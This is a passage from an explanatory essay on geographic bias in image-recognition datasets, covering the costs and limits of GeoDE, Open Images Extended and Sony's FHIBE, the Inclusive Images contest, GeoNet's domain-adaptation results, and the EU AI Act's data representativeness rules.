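The gains might also have come from the style of the photos. GeoDE and Dollar Street both show ordinary objects in use, while ImageNet's pictures come from the web. To check this, Ramaswamy and colleagues added photos from one region at a time and measured accuracy both there and in Europe. If only the style mattered, accuracy should have risen about equally in both. It rose in Europe, but rose more in relative terms in the region that supplied the photos, so local content mattered too. Accuracy was still rising when the team ran out of regional photos.

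### What a picture costs

One reported cost for GeoDE is $1.08 per photo, but the version of the paper published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, gives about $0.87, or $54,000 in total, excluding the researchers' time. At the lower price, the photos used for training cost about $26,000. The training took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

That is cheap for a gain of 10 points in Africa, but at GeoDE's price, the 400 million pictures used to pretrain CLIP would cost about $350 million. Paid photos therefore make more sense for testing a model, or for the last stage of its training, than for replacing web photos in pretraining.

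Google has collected photos from volunteers instead. *Adding Diversity to Images with Open Images Extended* (Batra and Barnes, 2018) announced a set of more than 478,000 pictures donated through the company's Crowdsource app. The pictures show household objects, plants, animals, food and people at work. Most come from India (more than 80 per cent, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues), with fewer from the Middle East, Africa and Latin America.

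The donations help India considerably. In the original Open Images, 2 per cent of the pictures with a known location were Indian. If the same was true of the whole set, the new pictures would raise India's share to about 6 per cent. The donations do much less for places where few people used the app. Google also blurred all the faces to protect privacy. In the 2017 bridegroom test, faces had the most influence on the classifier's output, so these photos might not help much with that failure.

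### Photos taken with consent

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) cost far more per picture, partly because it shows people. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants submitted photos of themselves, reported their own ancestry, skin tone and pronouns, and signed a form explaining how others would use the data. Their median pay was 12 times the local minimum wage, and they can withdraw later and keep the money.

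Sony spent nearly $308,500 on 28,703 photos, or $10.75 each, and about $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. Only 36 per cent of the photos are in the published set, so the total is about $74 per published photo, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. A second collection should cost less because it could reuse much of this preparation.

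Africa supplied 44.7 per cent of the photos, compared with an estimated 3.0 per cent in COCO. But low-income countries supplied only 0.3 per cent, or about 30 photos. Most of the rest came from countries that the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income. The project's rules may have contributed to the small share from low-income countries. All the instructions were in English, and participants had to pass a short English test (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). Residents of mainland China, four US states and countries under US sanctions could not take part.

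Sony forbids people to train models on FHIBE, except for methods that detect or reduce bias, so the dataset can reveal a gap but cannot fill it. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader explains that the dataset includes many demographic details, and Sony did not want anyone to use them to build race or gender classifiers.

One test on FHIBE shows why such details are useful. Xiang and colleagues covered the people in the photos and had CLIP identify the setting. CLIP became more accurate on indoor scenes and less accurate on outdoor ones. It had apparently learned to associate people, especially those of African ancestry, with being outdoors. Adding more photos of Africans would not necessarily remove this association, because the photos would also have to show them indoors often enough.

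Scores on consent-based photos may overstate how well a model handles everyday photos. In FHIBE, for example, subjects tend to stand close to the camera and near the centre of the picture, and models did better on it than on web pictures in many tasks.

### A thousand labels

*The Inclusive Images Competition* (Sculley, Ivanov and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest that Google announced in 2018 to test whether better training could make up for a skewed set of pictures. Entrants trained their models on 1.7 million Open Images pictures, mostly from North America and Western Europe. They could not use other data, pretrained models, or information about where a photo was taken.

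The organisers released a first test set of 33,000 pictures from other parts of the world, with labels for 1,000 of them. Entrants then had to submit a finished model, which the organisers tested on hidden pictures with a third mix of locations. The score was

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, so recall counts for more. A model with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8 scores 0.71, while one with these figures reversed scores 0.54.

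The winners, Ostyakov and Nikolenko (2019), in *Adapting Convolutional Neural Networks for Geographical Domain Shift*, used a simple method. They trained several standard networks on the original pictures, then retrained mainly the last layer of each using the 1,000 new labels. To make so few examples go further, they rotated, flipped, blurred and shifted the pictures. They also tried different mixtures of old and new pictures at this stage. Each row below gives the score for a group of networks:

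| Pictures used to retrain the last layer | Original regions | First test set | Hidden test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.741 | 0.336 | 0.248 |
| 90% original, 10% new | 0.747 | 0.445 | 0.290 |
| 50% original, 50% new | 0.715 | 0.550 | 0.347 |
| New only | 0.358 | 0.573 | 0.382 |
| Winning combination | 0.625 | 0.576 | 0.392 |

Using only the new labels raised the hidden score by more than half but halved the score on the original regions. An equal mixture kept most of the improvement and lost less than 3 points on the original regions. The mixtures' scores on the original regions may be somewhat inflated, because Ostyakov and Nikolenko used pictures from the validation set for those regions in the retraining.

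The contest had 7,178 possible labels, so 1,000 pictures were too few for the networks to learn what most of those things look like elsewhere. Ostyakov and Nikolenko think the main benefit came from learning how often each label occurs. They found few objects whose appearance changed much between regions, but large differences in how common the labels were.

A change in frequency can alter the right answer even when the picture stays the same. For a picture $x$ that might show a rickshaw or a car,

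$$\frac{P(\text{rickshaw} \mid x)}{P(\text{car} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{rickshaw})}{P(x \mid \text{car})} \times \frac{P(\text{rickshaw})}{P(\text{car})}$$

Suppose certain visible features are ten times as likely in a photo of a rickshaw as in a photo of a car. If the training data has 100 cars for every rickshaw, a photo with those features has about a 9 per cent chance of showing a rickshaw. In a city with two cars for every rickshaw, the chance is 83 per cent. Retraining the last layer can correct for this difference without teaching the network any new features.

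The winning method also benefited from luck, because the hidden pictures came from much the same places as the first test set. Ostyakov and Nikolenko suspect the organisers did not intend this overlap. The contest therefore shows that a small labelled sample from the places where a model will be tested is valuable, but it gives little evidence about how a model would do in a region from which it had no sample.

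### Adapting without new labels

Labels cost money, so researchers have long tried to adapt models using unlabelled pictures from a new place. In a typical method, the network learns to classify labelled pictures from the old place while making its features for the two places hard to tell apart. If the features match, a classifier trained on one place should work in the other.

Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker, in *GeoNet* (2023), tested eight such methods on photos from the United States and Asia, most of them from Flickr. One part of their collection covers 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and railway stations, and another covers 600 kinds of object. To find more Asian scenes, they translated their search terms into Hindi, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. These are the results for the single best guess:

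| Training | Test photos | Scenes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled US photos | United States | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Labelled US photos | Asia | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| Labelled US and unlabelled Asian photos, best of eight methods | Asia | 34.7% | 36.7% |
| Labelled Asian photos | Asia | 49.6% | 60.4% |

None of the adaptation methods beat the unadapted model, and the same was true for models trained in Asia and tested in the United States. Those models also scored poorly, with 21.0 per cent on American scenes and 40.4 per cent on American objects. Because models did badly in both directions, it is unlikely that the Asian photos were simply harder to recognise.

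Kalluri and colleagues divide the differences between places into three kinds. A thing's surroundings may differ (context), the thing itself may look different (design), or it may be more or less common (prior). If $y$ is the label, $f$ the object and $b$ the background, they write the probability of a labelled picture as

$$P(b, f, y) = P(b \mid y) \times P(f \mid y) \times P(y)$$

The formula assumes that, for a given label, the object and its background vary independently. This is a simplification, since a charcoal stove is more likely than an electric one to stand in a yard. But separating object from background helps explain particular mistakes. A model trained on US photos classified an Asian kitchen as an art studio because it relied on the background. In another picture, it located an oil lamp correctly but labelled it a bouquet.

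To see how much category frequencies mattered, the team made a smaller collection with 200 to 300 pictures in each category. The accuracy gap between the United States and Asia narrowed from 20.1 to 12.9 points for scenes and from 19.4 to 15.4 for objects. Accuracy in Asia rose by about 6 points for scenes but only 0.3 for objects, where most of the narrowing came from worse results in the United States. Balancing also removed about a quarter of the categories, so these comparisons are rough. Still, frequencies seem to explain less of the problem here than in the 2018 contest.

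They may also explain why the adaptation methods failed. Monasteries are more common in the Asian photos, and baseball stadiums are more common in the American ones. A method designed to make the two collections look alike can match monasteries with stadiums, because it has no information that they are different things.

Together, the two studies suggest that a developer needs labels from the places where a model will be used, not just pictures. It is less clear how many labels are needed. A thousand may be enough to correct the frequencies, but GeoNet's successful models learned from about 187,000 labelled Asian scenes and 69,000 objects. Kalluri and colleagues also tested networks first trained on hundreds of millions or even billions of web pictures. After further training on US photos, these too did worse on Asian photos than networks trained on labelled Asian photos. The study is from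 2023, so it does not cover recent models.

The Asian photos are an imperfect sample too, because Asia is more varied than the United States and Flickr had few pictures from many of Asia's poorer countries. *GeoNet* also warns of a possible indirect bias towards the United States, because Americans dominate the site.

### What European law requires

A developer may know all this and still decide that local data costs too much. The European Union's AI Act will make some developers pay for it anyway. The amended law, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the data used to develop high-risk AI systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for their purpose. Developers must also look for harmful biases and gaps in the data and work out how to address them.

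Under paragraph 4, the data must take into account the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. For example, a system that assesses job interviews in Portugal should not rely on data about how candidates in California dress and behave. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes, adds that regulators should presume a system meets this requirement if its developer trained and tested it on data from the intended setting.

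These duties do not apply yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that lawmakers postponed the rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery. It also reports that most of the technical standards meant to help companies comply are still unfinished.

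Article 10 covers only high-risk systems, and the Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. A general image model therefore does not fall under Article 10 merely because it has many uses. A photo app that fails to recognize Hindu weddings would ordinarily fall outside Article 10 too. A recruitment tool built on a general image model has to comply, but the company that builds it may find it hard to check billions of web pictures that another firm collected.

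Even where Article 10 applies, it protects people in the place of intended use. A system for Portugal can satisfy paragraph 4 with no data from Kenya, which is reasonable if nobody will use it there. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy for each region and does not require companies to make their products work well outside Europe. Migrants in Portugal have a better claim to representation in the data, because the data must also suit the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used.

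### Who owns the pictures?

Collecting photos in poorer countries can resemble other kinds of extraction, in which local people supply the raw material and foreign institutions own the product. Princeton University owns GeoDE, including the copyright in every photo. Google's volunteers donated their photos. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that Dollar Street overcomes the problem of consent, but Xiang and colleagues object that Gapminder did not collect the photos for AI development. The objection seems right, since a family that agrees to appear on an educational website has not agreed to help test a company's software.

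Fair pay addresses part of this complaint and the right to withdraw a little more, but local control would go further. A university, archive or community group in the country could decide what to photograph, hold the rights, and license the pictures for agreed uses while refusing others. Local control could also prevent mistakes such as defining "stove" in a way that excludes the stoves local people use.

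GeoDE, Open Images Extended and FHIBE were not under local control, so we cannot tell from them what local control would cost or how much it would improve accuracy. Local control also requires deciding who speaks for a community, since a national archive might neglect a minority just as a foreign company would. If people are free to refuse to take part, some will, and developers should accept the resulting gaps.

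### Privacy and visibility

Developers can protect privacy by leaving people out, as GeoDE does, but then they cannot collect wedding photos. Sony's FHIBE includes people, but only one or two consenting participants per picture. Sony excluded children and used an image generator to paint over bystanders, so a photo of a crowded wedding would lose nearly all its guests. Even with these precautions, Hutiri and Hoag say that Sony cannot guarantee anonymity.

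More photos of a group can also make its members easier to track, which Xiang and colleagues call "hypervisibility". They suggest finding the cause of a failure before collecting more faces. In one test, systems that check whether two photos show the same person were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she". The team traced the lower accuracy to more varied hairstyles. A developer could make the system less sensitive to hair instead of photographing more women from groups that already face surveillance.

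Detecting bias may require sensitive information, such as ethnic origin. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July law amending the AI Act, lets providers and users of AI systems outside the high-risk category process such data to find and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies asked for strict limits of this kind in January.

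### Lower scores at home

Local data can lower a model's score on standard tests, as multilingual captions did on ImageNet. This is a real loss for users whose pictures resemble those tests, but a developer can compare it with the gain elsewhere. In the 2018 contest, the equal mixture lost 0.027 on the original regions and gained 0.099 on the hidden pictures. If $w$ is the share of users' pictures that resemble the hidden ones, the average score improves when

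$$0.099\,w > 0.027\,(1 - w)$$

or when $w$ is more than about 21 per cent. For the networks retrained only on new labels, $w$ would have to exceed 74 per cent. A company with most of its customers in the United States might reasonably reject those networks, but it would need few users elsewhere before the mixture paid off.

An average weights every picture equally, which may not suit the purpose. A developer might accept a slightly lower average to avoid very poor results in one region. The developer could also keep separate last layers for different places, since they are small and take little compute to train, but would then need to know where each user is and whose customs the picture shows.

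### Pictures go out of date

Any collection records a culture at particular moments. FHIBE's photos date from 2011 to 2024, and some of the clothes and phones in them already look old. Sony calls FHIBE a living dataset because the company intends to replace photos when participants withdraw, but that does not ensure the dataset keeps up with how people live. A model trained on old photos might treat the way a family cooked in 2015 as the authentic way to cook in that family's country.

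Developers can reduce this problem by recording when each photo was taken and repeating the collection. At GeoDE's price, a new edition every five years would cost about $11,000 a year, excluding researchers' time. People in each region could revise the list of objects as well as supply the pictures, so that the new edition would not be limited to the objects that mattered to researchers in 2023. The old edition would still be useful, because testing the same model on both would help show how much of a change in its score came from the pictures.
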